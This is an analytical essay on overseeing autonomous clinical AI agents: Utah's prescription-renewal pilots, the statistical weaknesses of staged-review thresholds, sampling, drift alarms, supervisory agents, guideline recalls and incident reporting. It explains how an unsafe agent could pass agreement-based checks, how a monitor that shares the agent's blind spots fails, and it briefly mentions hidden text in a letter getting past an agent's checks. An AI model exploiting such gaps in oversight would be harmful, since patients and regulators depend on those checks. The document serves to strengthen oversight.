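Once an agent is treating patients, each reviewed case adds evidence that the operator can use to argue for less review. In a common three-stage plan, clinicians first approve every decision before it takes effect, then review every decision afterwards, and finally check only a sample. Utah has put versions of this plan into agreements with several companies, so its pilots are a good place to see whether the conditions for moving between stages test safety.

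### Utah's agreements

To renew a prescription through Doctronic, a patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the photograph against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. The patient then answers questions about whether the drug is working, its side effects, her other medicines, her allergies and recent changes in her health. The service costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Legion Health offers a similar service for psychiatric drugs. Nolla Health's agent diagnoses acne and writes the first prescription.

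| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent may do | Renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days | Renew maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as antidepressants | Diagnose low-risk acne and prescribe treatments for the skin |
| What it may not do | Start or change treatment; renew controlled drugs | The same, and no benzodiazepines or antipsychotics | Prescribe tablets; treat under-18s, severe acne, or anyone pregnant or breastfeeding |
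| When a clinician takes over | Complex cases, conflicting information, possible complications, or a request from the patient or pharmacist | Suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects, pregnancy, or a request from the patient | A patient outside the limits above, a safety concern, or a request from the patient |
| First stage | A physician approves the first 250 renewals in each drug group | A physician approves the first 250; agreement must exceed 98% | Two physicians approve every prescription; agreement must reach 95%, with no missed hard stops |
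| Second stage | Physicians review the next 1,000 afterwards | Physicians review the next 1,000 afterwards; agreement must exceed 99% | Physicians review prescriptions weekly |
| Third stage | Physicians check 5–10% each month | Physicians check a random sample each month | Physicians check at least 10% each month, and every reported harm or disagreement |

The Legion column is based on a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and the Nolla column is based on the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Nolla's pilot is one of three that the state added in October 2026. In the other two, August AI will renew existing prescriptions and Expect Fitness will offer physical therapy exercises. A physician will approve each August AI renewal until the company meets the benchmarks in its agreement. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management,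 women's health* that the new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

The oldest and vaguest agreement is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. It requires the agent to refer a case when "clinical complexity exceeds predetermined safety thresholds", but doesn't list the thresholds. An outside tester therefore can't check whether the agent follows them, as they could check whether Legion's agent halts when a patient mentions suicide.

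The agreement also names benchmarks for each stage but sets no pass marks. They include the share of requests that the agent approves, how often physicians agree with it, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, patient satisfaction, and speed. None of these benchmarks measures harm, and a company could raise the approval rate by making its agent less careful. But Doctronic must report any harm it becomes aware of, along with complaints, the numbers of requests accepted and denied, and how often physicians agreed with each type of decision.

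### Testing the thresholds

Legion's thresholds look demanding. More than 98% agreement in 250 requests allows at most four disagreements, and more than 99% in the next 1,000 allows at most nine.

Suppose that physicians ought to refuse one request in 200, perhaps because the patient has developed a heart problem that makes the drug dangerous, and that the agent approves every request while the reviewing physicians refuse exactly the right ones. They would disagree with the agent an average of 1.25 times in the first 250 requests and five times in the next 1,000. Both figures are well within the limits, so the agent has about a 96% chance of passing both stages even though it never stops an unsafe renewal. If physicians ought to refuse one request in 100, the agent would still pass both stages about 41% of the time.

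Careless review makes it easier for the agent to pass. If the physicians notice only 60% of the unsafe requests, the expected number of disagreements in the second stage falls from five to three.

The same thresholds can block a safe agent. An agent that catches every unsafe request might still differ from physicians in 2% of cases over trivial matters, such as whether to renew for 60 days or 90. It would have about a 44% chance of passing the first stage and about a 0.5% chance of passing the second.

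Legion's agent has to halt for suicidal thoughts, pregnancy and several other conditions, so it differs from the approve-everything agent in this example. The example also assumes that unsafe requests are rare. If a fifth of requests needed refusing, an agent that approved everything would fail within days. But the agreement rate alone can't show whether the agent is good at spotting unsafe requests or has met very few of them.

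The state should therefore measure missed refusals directly, as the share of unsafe requests that the agent approves. Ordinary requests include too few unsafe ones for this. If one in 200 were unsafe, all 1,250 would include only about six. As with clonidine, testers have to write the cases themselves, for example about a supposed patient on a blood thinner who mentions black stools. If the agent caught all of 60 such requests, its miss rate for similar cases would probably be below 5%.

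Nolla's rule against missed hard stops comes closer to this, but the miss rate should be calculated only among patients who meet a condition for a hard stop. Among 300 patients, perhaps 15 would. Even if the agent halted correctly for all 15, its true miss rate could still be as high as 18%.

The severity of disagreements matters as much as their number. An agent that twice renews a blood thinner for someone who is bleeding is more dangerous than one that disagrees with physicians 20 times about antihistamines, but it scores better if only the number of disagreements counts. About three months into Utah's pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians on a published risk scale and that none was worse than "minor-to-moderate risk", but no pass mark depends on these ratings.

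Results should also be separated by type of drug. If blood thinners make up 2% of requests, 1,250 requests include only 25 for blood thinners, and an agent that handled all 25 correctly could still be mishandling up to 11% of such requests. Doctronic's signed agreement would have moved the whole service to the second stage after 250 patients, whatever drugs they took. Under the revised rule, each drug group needs 250 filled prescriptions, and the state must also approve the move. This is an improvement, but a group's results can still hide errors with a dangerous drug. Doctronic's list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban and rivaroxaban, two much stronger blood thinners, so that group could reach 250 mostly with aspirin prescriptions.

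### Results from the first nine months

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data Doctronic had reported to the state, and the public radio station KUER published the data on 22 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. Doctronic itself has publicly reported 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events.

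The 97% agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds because it counts every case in which either the first or a second reviewer agreed with the AI. The first physician to review a recommendation agreed with it 91% of the time. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives these results for the first five months, when the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, and the state has since begun an independent review.

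A second opinion is a sensible way to settle a dispute, since the first physician may be wrong. Second reviewers sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputes, which raised the score. But if they saw only the disputed cases, their review could not have lowered the score, because it would have missed any mistakes the AI and the first physician shared in the 91% of cases where they agreed. Second reviewers should also examine a random sample of the agreed cases, without knowing which cases were disputed.

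The direction of the disagreements also matters. For every 1,000 requests, the published rates imply that the AI recommended 720 renewals and physicians disagreed with it about 90 times. If the physicians mostly approved requests that the AI had declined, the AI was too cautious, and the main harm was delay. If all 90 were renewals that a physician refused, one in eight of the AI's approvals was wrong. Doctronic has to report agreement separately for acceptances and denials, so the state should be able to tell which kind of disagreement was more common, and it should publish both figures.

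Even the 97% would fail Legion's first threshold. It is also lower than the figure cited when the pilot was introduced. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) quoted a state spokesperson as saying that Doctronic's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. This figure seems to come from the company's study of 500 urgent-care consultations, where the AI's treatment plans matched the clinicians' 99.2% of the time. Urgent care is a different task from renewals, and the company did the comparison itself.

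The claim of no adverse events is also based on a small number of cases. With fewer than 600 completed renewals, the true rate of harm could be as high as one in 200 even if someone had followed up every patient. Physicians were still approving every renewal in July, so most of the results come from the AI and its reviewers working together.

At this pace the stages will take a long time. Doctronic's list sorts its drugs into at least nine classes. If these are the groups that advance separately, they need at least 2,250 filled prescriptions in total, and no more than two groups could have reached 250 by the end of September. At fewer than 70 completed renewals a month, it would take almost three years for all nine to reach 250, which is about the longest that Utah law lets a pilot run. Rarely requested drugs would take longer. The state may come under pressure to lower the required numbers,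 but it would be safer to leave the slow groups under full review.

Fortune (2026) reports that Doctronic's founders hope to add new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics, if renewals prove safe. Safe renewals would be weak evidence that new prescriptions are safe, because a renewal starts from a clinician's existing diagnosis and a drug the patient has already tolerated, and a request for a new antibiotic comes with neither.

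### The dispute over the pilot

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and ask whether the drug still works. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), board chair Alan Smith gave the example of blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list and become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. Smith often finds that patients' circumstances have changed after six months.

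The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They also cited the agent's questions about side effects and interactions, the rule that patients must see a physician regularly, and the state's power to cancel the pilot.

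This was a good reason not to suspend the pilot in April, but it isn't a reason to reduce review later. For the later stages, the officials relied on Doctronic first showing "consistent safety", so it matters a lot what evidence it has to provide. They invited the board to examine agreement rates and escalations, but these can't reveal a mistake that the AI and the physicians both make.

Missing records could easily cause such mistakes. The Surescripts record lists the drugs a patient has received, but not her kidney results, her blood pressure or a new diagnosis. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), from May, accepts that this information matters most in chronic disease, which is exactly what the pilot treats. It considers three options:

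- **A hard requirement.** Doctronic could renew a drug only after retrieving the patient's health record or giving the patient a free telehealth appointment.
- **A soft requirement.** Doctronic would have to recommend one of these, and record the reason if the patient declined.
- **No change.**

The Office chose the soft requirement because a hard one might shut out the people the pilot could help most. One estimate it cites is that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also argues that ordinary renewals are often based on no better information. Covering doctors work through queues of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. Going without drugs also harms patients, and the memorandum cites an estimate that not taking medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 deaths a year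 in the United States.

The comparison with ordinary care is fair, but the case for the soft requirement has two weak points. The list in the signed agreement includes ramipril, spironolactone and levothyroxine, for which doctors normally order regular blood tests, although the Office says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The Office also relies on physicians reviewing every renewal, but later stages remove that safeguard. A hard requirement looks acceptable for the minority of drugs that need recent results, and people without a doctor could still renew the other drugs on the list.

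The memorandum proposes part of this for particular drugs. Before every renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, it proposes questions about bleeding, with current laboratory values on file and a physician visit at about day 90. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, it proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal. It also proposes removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and the state has since done so. Finally, it proposes deleting the part of Doctronic's terms of service that says the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

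Outside opinion of Utah's pilot has been mixed. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2026) credits it with "meaningful safeguards", including review of the first 250 patients, while the American Medical Association has warned that renewals are not routine checkboxes. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah can waive only its own rules, not federal ones, but with the FDA holding back, the state's agreements are the main control on these agents.

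In October, Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state had since strengthened its checks. Evaluators from outside the state government will vet new proposals before approval. Auditing firms and academic health organisations will examine decision logs and stress-test the agents' safeguards, so the evidence will no longer come only from the companies.

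In November the Office published a draft law for the 2027 session. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), review would count as "meaningful" only if a licensed clinician evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and can change or reject it. Checking a sample, checking afterwards, or review by a clinician with too many cases or too little time or information would not count. An agent in the second or third stage of any Utah pilot would therefore lack meaningful review. It would need a temporary agreement with the state, and whoever controls it could be sued for malpractice as a health care provider.

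The draft rightly excludes hurried approval, but sampling can still be useful. It can show when an agent has started to go wrong, even though it protects few of the patients in the sample.

### How much to keep checking

Suppose clinicians check a random fraction *f* of the agent's decisions and catch a share *c* of the harmful ones they check. On average, the agent will have made 1/(*fc*) harmful decisions by the time they catch the first. With a 10% sample and careful review that catches 70%, this is about 14 harmful decisions. With a 5% sample it is about 29, or 100 if the review is hurried and catches 20%.

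A percentage is also a poor way to set the sample size, because precision depends mainly on how many cases clinicians check. Doctronic completes fewer than 70 renewals a month, so a 5–10% sample is between three and seven cases, which is too few to reveal problems unless they are very common. A company with 50,000 renewals a month would have to check at least 2,500, which may be more than it needs. The agreements could instead require clinicians to check a minimum number of cases, such as 100 a month, or every case if there are fewer.

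The sample can vary by drug. Doctronic's list includes vitamin C and melatonin as well as apixaban. Clinicians could check every apixaban renewal and very few vitamin renewals. They should still choose some cases at random from the whole list, because the next problem may involve a drug that nobody considered risky.

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in how well an agent performs after deployment. It can happen because the developer updates the model, patients start to use the service differently, a pharmacy network changes the format of its records, or a drug gets a new safety warning. Suppose clinicians normally disagree with 1% of sampled renewals, and the hospital investigates if they disagree with at least four out of 100 in a month. With no drift, a false alarm would occur in about 2% of months. If the true disagreement rate rose to 4%, the alarm would go off in 57% of months, so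 the hospital would usually discover the problem within two months. A sample of only seven renewals would rarely reveal it.

Software can check for other signs of drift every day without taking clinicians' time. These include the share of requests the agent approves, how often it refers cases, the mix of drugs and the amount of missing data. If approvals jumped from 72% to 85% in the week after an update, someone should find out why before the month's sample is ready. The agent might have stopped referring harmless cases or stopped asking about bleeding.

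Utah would like to see the first explanation. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Doctronic had been too cautious and often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors. Fewer referrals would make the service more useful, but a less cautious agent is in effect a new version, and agreement with the cautious version is weak evidence for the new one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states that its agreements ensure a company "gains nothing by escalating less". That is hard to believe, because a renewal earns $4 and a few minutes of a physician's time can cost more.

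### When to restore full review

An operator that reduces review needs rules for restoring it, agreed before anything goes wrong, because after a serious harm the operator will have reasons to call it an isolated case. In Utah's care pathway pilots, such as Nolla's, a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach must be reported to the state within 24 hours. The agent then stops acting alone and physicians go back to reviewing everything. Doctronic's original agreement has no such automatic rule, though the state can end the agreement at any time.

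Severe harm is a late signal, so the rules should also cover earlier ones. The table gives illustrative rules for a renewal agent.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent misses a hard stop, or a patient comes to serious harm | Clinicians approve every renewal until an investigation finds the cause |
| Clinicians disagree with four or more of 100 sampled renewals in a month | Clinicians approve every renewal in the affected drug groups |
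| The developer replaces the language model or makes the agent less cautious | Each drug group repeats the first stage, unless tests on stored cases justify a shorter one |
| The connection to prescription records fails | The agent stops renewing, and clinicians handle urgent requests |
| Follow-up reaches fewer than 80% of patients | Review stays at its current level |

Restoring review for one drug group is usually better than restoring it for all, because unnecessary review delays treatment. The exception is a fault that could affect any drug, such as the agent matching a patient to someone else's record.

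These rules work only if enough clinicians are available. If full review resumed for an agent that handles 5,000 renewals a month, it would take 333 hours of careful work each month, roughly the full-time work of two physicians. A company that has let its reviewers go to save money can't restore review when it needs to. Patients would then run out of tablets, or a few tired doctors would approve thousands of renewals at a glance. The agreement should require the company to keep reviewers on call and to practise the return to full review at least once before the agent acts alone. Regular sampling also keeps those reviewers in practice.

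### Following up patients

A renewal agent receives little information about what happens after the prescription reaches the pharmacy. A patient who bleeds goes to an emergency department, where staff may never find out that an AI renewed the drug. Doctronic has to report harm "of which Participant becomes aware", so a company that never asks about harm could meet this duty and truthfully report no adverse events.

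The company should instead contact patients at fixed times, such as two weeks and three months after a renewal, and ask about new symptoms, hospital visits and whether they are taking the drug. The AI Consult trial in Kenya obtained outcomes for nearly all its patients by telephone. A message in an app will reach fewer, and people who are in hospital or have died will not answer it. The state could identify them by checking the list of patients against hospital and death records. To interpret the results, it would need the same figures for patients who renew the same drugs through an ordinary clinic.

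Follow-up should include the people the agent turned away. In Doctronic's first nine months, the AI left more than 1,700 requests uncompleted. Some of those patients will have seen a doctor, but others may have stopped taking a drug they needed. Without this information, a very cautious agent looks safe because the harm from its refusals goes unrecorded. The same follow-up could show whether the pilot helps anyone. About three months after launch, the state had only anecdotes about benefits and had scheduled most outcome measures for later stages.

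### A second agent as supervisor

Software could check every decision for much less than a clinician's review costs. ADVOCATE, a programme of the US government's health research agency ARPA-H, plans to develop an agent that manages heart disease and a separate agent that monitors it. Doctronic's agreement already includes a simpler version, in which a language model assesses every conversation for quality and safety.

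A supervisory agent is attractive because it can check every decision. If it catches only 40% of harmful decisions, it will catch the first after an average of 2.5 have been made, compared with 14 for careful physicians who check a tenth of all decisions. It can also act before the patient gets the drug.

However, the two agents may share errors, as a planner and a judge built on the same model can. Even if they use different models, both may read the same record with a diagnosis missing, and the supervisor will then approve the decision every time.

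An ordinary accuracy test hides this problem. Suppose testers plant 200 faults in patients' records and the cardiology agent misses 20. The supervisor, tested alone on all 200, catches 180, or 90%. If its errors were independent of the cardiology agent's, it should catch about 18 of the 20 missed faults. If it catches only eight, its catch rate on those faults is 40%. Developers should report this rate, because the supervisor matters only when the cardiology agent has failed.

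They can improve it by giving the supervisor a different model and different information, such as potassium results taken directly from the laboratory. That still doesn't help if the patient never mentioned a drug she buys without a prescription.

Human reviewers make some of these errors too if they see only the conversation and the Surescripts record, so clinicians who check a sample also need the full health record and a way to reach the patient. They should take most of their cases from decisions the supervisor approved, because nobody else will question those.

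## Sharing care plans, safety evidence and incident reports

When a hospital finds a fault in its agent, other hospitals that use the same model or guideline probably have it too. If the first hospital fixes its own copy without telling others, clinicians elsewhere have to discover the fault themselves, perhaps after it has harmed someone. Hospitals and developers can share the medical knowledge that agents act on, evidence about how well a plan worked, and reports of failures. Sharing medical knowledge saves each hospital from translating the same guideline and making its own mistakes. Pooled evidence covers groups of patients too small for one hospital to study, such as those on clonidine. Failure reports let a hospital fix a fault before it affects its own patients.

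### Repertoire, an open library of guidelines

John Fox's group started OpenClinical in 2001 as a website about decision support. In 2005 the group began work on a successor to publish guidelines that software could run. The successor's library, Repertoire, holds these guidelines as "publets" (from "publication" and "applet"). They are usually written in PROforma, and anyone may read, download and adapt them for another hospital or country.

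Fox and Khan asked what the publisher of such a library owes to patients, clinicians and the companies whose agents use it. They proposed publishing several kinds of information with each publet:

- who wrote it and when, its scope, its provenance and the grade of its evidence
- possibly a safety case, as rigorous as the use requires
- how often people have used it, when and by whom
- outcomes, either from users or from software that follows patients' records
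- its goal, the conditions a patient must meet, and any consequences for later care, in a form that an agent can reason about

The evidence grade is easy to misread because it describes only the research behind a recommendation. A programmer can still encode a well-supported recommendation incorrectly. Outcome data could reveal the mistake, but only if someone follows up the patients.

In Fox and Khan's story of the patient with diabetes, high blood pressure and breathlessness, the planning service uses this information to check an asthma publet based on the guideline from the British Thoracic Society and its Scottish partner, SIGN. The service finds that the publet is current and doesn't conflict with her existing treatment.

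A thorough search of a real asthma pathway should have found at least one conflict. Doctors treat severe asthma attacks with steroid tablets, which raise blood sugar and can make her diabetes harder to control. If she takes a beta-blocker for her blood pressure, it could be narrowing her airways. The software can find these conflicts only if somebody has recorded them in a form it can search, so "no conflicts found" may mean that nobody has done so.

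The check that the publet is current has a similar weakness, because it depends on someone updating the label. In November 2024, NICE, the British Thoracic Society and SIGN published a joint guideline that replaced the older advice on diagnosing asthma and treating it long term. They told doctors not to prescribe a reliever inhaler without an inhaled steroid. A publet from 2014 would still run without errors, and it would still be labelled current until someone changed the label.

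### What became of the project

Oxford University Innovation's *OpenClinical.net Poster* (2015) announced an aim to expand Repertoire's 50 or so applications into a comprehensive library for health and social care. NICE alone had about 200 guidelines at the time. The platform could produce new content quickly. *Rapid translation of clinical guidelines into executable knowledge* (Fox, 2020) describes using it to turn COVID-19 guidance from March 2020 into executable care pathways.

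Fox died in August 2021. Digital Health's *A tribute to ‘inspiring, witty and pioneering’ John Fox* (2021) still put the library at just over fifty examples, and one of OpenClinical's directors appealed in the comments for help to continue the work. Some of the software has survived, including OpenClinical's *PROformajs*, an open-source program for running PROforma guidelines. Listings on npm, a public collection of JavaScript software, show that developers were still releasing related tools in about 2024.

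The PROforma language spread further than the Repertoire library. A former business partner of Fox's wrote below the tribute that PROforma symptom checkers had handled millions of consultations for NHS Direct, and that GPs in New Zealand had used PROforma-based decision support more than three million times. Organisations that needed those services paid to maintain them, whereas Repertoire depended on volunteer experts to write and update its publets, which is probably why it stopped growing.

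American libraries have had similar trouble. MedCity News reports that guideline.gov, a federal collection of guideline summaries, closed in 2018 because of funding cuts. AHRQ's *CDS Connect Maintenance and Update* (2022) describes a government library, started in 2016, for sharing decision support. Its contents are free, but *Lessons Learned from a National Initiative Promoting Publicly Available Standards Based Clinical Decision Support* reports that some are readier for use than others.

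### What the current standards carry

HL7 maintains FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records that includes a format for shareable plans called PlanDefinition. HL7's *Resource PlanDefinition* explains that each action in a plan can have a trigger, a condition, required inputs and a goal. For the blood-pressure agent, the trigger could be a new week of home readings, the condition an average above target, and one required input a recent potassium result. Applying the plan to a patient produces specific requests, such as an order for a blood test.

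The format has optional fields for a plan's purpose, approval date and supporting evidence, so a plan can be valid without including a reason for stopping at a potassium of 5.5. Another hospital that wants to raise the limit to 5.8 then can't tell whether 5.5 came from a trial, a quirk of one laboratory or a committee compromise.

HL7's *Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2024), a further standard for whole guidelines, is meant to stop each site from translating guidelines for itself, which duplicates work and introduces errors. The draft of its next version acknowledges that shared content still needs local mapping, staff and maintenance. Suppose a shared rule retrieves the latest potassium result, but one hospital stores bedside tests under a different code from laboratory tests. The rule will run there without an error message and may use last month's laboratory result instead of this morning's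 bedside one.

The same draft advises software agents that work with guidelines to identify the exact version, record unresolved assumptions, and take clinical ambiguities to a responsible reviewer. HL7's *Methodology* recommends publishing the reasons for design decisions, which would settle the question about 5.5 if authors did it consistently.

The World Health Organization (WHO) designed its SMART Guidelines for countries that want to adapt its recommendations. WHO's *SMART Guidelines Starter Kit* describes one layer that gives software developers structured requirements, followed by a machine-readable layer. A kit for measuring blood pressure at home during pregnancy appeared in July 2025. A country still has to specify which drugs its clinics stock and who responds to a high reading at night. The machine-readable layer also takes time to produce, and HL7 describes WHO's antenatal guide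 in FHIR as a working draft.

HL7's *CDS Hooks* specifies how advice reaches a clinician at a particular moment, such as when she signs an order. The record system calls an outside service, which should respond in about half a second with "cards". Each card has a summary of under 140 characters, an urgency level and a source, and may suggest changes to the order. The service can also return "system actions", which the record system may apply without showing them to anyone. This is a standardised form of Fox and Khan's switch.

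A card has no field for the version of the rule that produced it. A record system can report accepted and overridden cards to the service, but it doesn't report ignored ones. If clinicians accept 100 cards, override 50 and ignore 850, the service receives feedback on only 150, so the acceptance rate appears to be 67% when it is actually 10%.

Language-model agents increasingly use general-purpose protocols to connect to tools and to each other. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets an agent find out what a tool does, which inputs it takes, and how to call it. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from 2025, lets one agent hand a task to another and follow its progress without access to the other's internal workings. Neither was designed for medicine. A drug-interaction tool can return "no interaction found" without indicating that its database is two years old or that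 it never received the patient's kidney results. A hospital can require every clinical tool to return the version of its knowledge base and a list of missing inputs, but the protocols don't require this.

### One correction and five hospitals

In 2016 the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, warned that a widely used computer system for GPs had been miscalculating some patients' risk of heart disease and stroke. Practices had to find and reassess the affected patients. The risk is greater with an agent that prescribes, because a wrong rule can lead directly to an order.

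Suppose a published guideline lets agents propose spironolactone for treatment-resistant high blood pressure if potassium is 5.4 mmol/L or below. The limit should be 4.5, but someone swapped the digits. The publisher corrects version 2.3.0 and releases the result as 3.0.0. The first number goes up because HL7's *Artifact Lifecycle* classifies a change in which patients a recommendation covers as major. The table shows what could happen at five hospitals.

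| Hospital | How its agent gets the rule | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| A | Loads the latest version every night | Uses the right limit the next day |
| B | Names version 2.3.0 exactly | Keeps the error until someone edits the reference |
| C | Installs minor updates automatically and tests major ones first | Keeps the error while 3.0.0 waits for testing |
| D | Copied the rule into its own plan last year | Keeps the error, and a search for the guideline's name may not find it |
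| E | Has a language model read a stored copy of the guideline | Keeps the error until someone replaces the copy, and may repeat it from earlier notes |

Hospital A was lucky, because it would have loaded the original mistake just as quickly. The other hospitals had good reasons to control updates, since a safety case covers particular versions. But hospital C's policy delays the corrections that matter most, because it classifies changes to who gets a drug as major.

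HL7's version rules provide little help with a recall. A publisher can mark the old version "retired", but that status doesn't distinguish a dangerous version from an outdated one. The rules recommend notifying other systems if someone changes a status by mistake, but set out no procedure for warning users about a dangerous rule. Hospital B also can't safely force a new component into the old package. HL7's *Canonical Resource Management Infrastructure Implementation Guide* warns that overriding versions this way can produce wrong and unsafe lists of medical codes.

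To find every affected patient, each hospital must already have stored certain facts about every decision:

- the versions of the agent, the language model and each rule it used
- the published rule from which any local copy came
- the input values, with their dates and units
- the plan offered, the clinician's response and the resulting order

The recall can then follow these steps:

1. The publisher issues an alert that names the faulty versions, the error, the patients at risk and how quickly hospitals must act.
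2. Each hospital searches its agents for those versions, for local copies, and for stored documents and notes that contain the wrong limit.
3. It blocks the faulty rule at once and sends the affected choices to clinicians until it has tested the new version.
4. It searches its decision records, from the day it installed the rule to the moment of the block, for spironolactone proposals with potassium above 4.5 or no recorded value.
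5. It traces each proposal to an order, contacts the patients who received the drug and tests their potassium, starting with those whose last result was highest.
6. It reports its findings to the publisher, even if it found no one. The publisher pursues hospitals that don't reply.

Suppose hospital B finds 80 such proposals with potassium above 4.5. Clinicians approved 60 of them, and 45 of those patients still take the drug. A search of current medicine lists would miss the other 15, some of whom may have stopped because their potassium rose. The 20 rejections show that reviewers had noticed something wrong in a quarter of the proposals, but nobody connected the cases.

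If the wrong limit had been too strict, patients would not have received a drug they needed, and there would be no orders to trace. The records therefore have to include decisions in which the agent proposed nothing.

### What incident schemes collect

In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause them if repeated. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. These duties don't cover decision-support software that the law exempts from device rules.

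In 2023 David Lyell and colleagues analysed 266 reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning. Problems with the data entering the device contributed to 82% of the events. Only 7% involved problems with how people used the device, but those were about four times as likely to have harmed someone. Most of the reports concerned devices with a narrow task, such as reading images, so they provide little evidence about agents that choose and revise plans.

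British manufacturers report serious incidents to the MHRA, and clinicians and patients can report problems through its Yellow Card scheme. NHS staff in England record safety events of all kinds in a separate national service. The same failure may therefore appear as a software fault in one system and a drug error in the other, with nothing to link the two records.

The EU's device regulations give manufacturers up to 15 days to report a serious incident, and less for a death. Manufacturers must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents, since this could be a sign that an agent is getting worse. The AI Act also requires incident reports, but for medical devices it requires them only for breaches of fundamental rights. Once the Act's rules for medical devices apply, hospitals will have to keep an agent's logs for at least six months. That may be too short for an agent that renews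 prescriptions, since a drug that has become unsuitable can take years to do harm.

All three systems focus on serious harm and on products that malfunction. A bad plan that a clinician rejects harms nobody, so it usually goes unreported, although investigators could learn as much about the agent from it as from a bad plan that a clinician approved. A language model that writes a bad plan also hasn't malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, and it may write a good one when the manufacturer reruns the case, so investigators need to know what the agent read and proposed at the time. The table gives an invented report from hospital B.

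| Field | Entry | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Agent 3.1; language model as updated on 2 March; guideline 2.3.0 | Identifies other hospitals at risk |
| Authority | Approval before action | Shows which safeguards should have worked |
| Evidence seen | Potassium 5.2 on 9 March; kidney results requested but not returned | Separates a wrong rule from missing data |
| Plan offered | Start spironolactone 25 mg; repeat potassium on day seven | Preserves what the reviewer actually saw |
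| Clinician's response | Approved unchanged after 40 seconds | Shows whether the review was hurried |
| Outcome | Potassium 6.4 on day seven; admitted to hospital | Establishes how serious the error was |
| Similar cases | 80 proposals in four months | Shows whether the fault is isolated |

Software can fill in most of these fields from the agent's log. Clinicians, who rarely have time for long forms, then only need to describe the outcome and confirm the facts. A hospital with 150 overrides a month can't investigate them all, but it can group them by rule and examine any group that grows.

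### The case against full openness

Privacy is the hardest objection to publishing incident reports in full. An agent may have read years of a patient's notes, and an unusual combination of age, disease and date can identify someone even without a name. A public summary could give the software versions, the type of error and its severity, while investigators keep the patient's details in a restricted file. That would be enough for another hospital to search its own records for similar errors.

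Hospitals also fear that a report will become evidence against them. Since 2005, American law has generally kept reports to approved patient safety organisations out of malpractice cases. Without such protection, staff would report less. But confidentiality can hide a pattern of incidents from patients and other hospitals. A reasonable compromise is to protect the hospital's analysis and opinions, but keep the facts in the medical record and have the hospital tell the injured patient what happened.

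Developers have a weaker case for secrecy. They may reasonably keep a model's design private, but another hospital can act on a version number and a description of the error without learning how the model works. But if others could copy an attack, such as a letter whose hidden text gets past an agent's checks, developers should have a short, fixed period to repair the fault before the details become public.

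Companies that report errors honestly can look worse than those that don't. If one company reports 40 errors and another reports four, the first may have better follow-up or ten times as many patients. Regulators should publish each company's error count with its number of cases, so that nobody has to rely on journalists to obtain the figures, as happened with Doctronic's results in Utah. They also need to check companies that report almost nothing.

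### When separate agents fail alike

Sharing also spreads mistakes. Suppose 20 hospitals each have a 5% chance a year of running an agent with a serious hidden fault. If their agents are unrelated, an average of one hospital is affected each year, and the chance that all 20 are affected at once is negligible. If they all use the same model and guideline, the average is the same, but each year there is a 5% chance that all 20 are affected and a 95% chance that none are.

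The second situation is worse even though the average is the same. All 20 hospitals would need to restore full review in the same week, so none could lend reviewers to the others. A hospital that compared its results with its neighbours' would not notice the error, because their results would be wrong in the same way.

Hospitals may not know when their agents rely on the same language model or guideline, because two companies can sell such agents under different names. A national register of the models and guidelines each agent uses would show regulators which agents a single fault could affect.

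Deliberately using different systems gives less protection than it seems to. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some problems were hard for everyone. Language models trained on similar text are also likely to make some of the same mistakes. Each extra guideline or model also needs its own testing.

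The better argument for common systems is that hospitals can learn from each other's failures. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that a sepsis prediction model from the records company Epic had missed two-thirds of the sepsis patients in their study. Hundreds of American hospitals had access to the model at the time, so one hospital's evaluation gave all the others a reason to check their own results.

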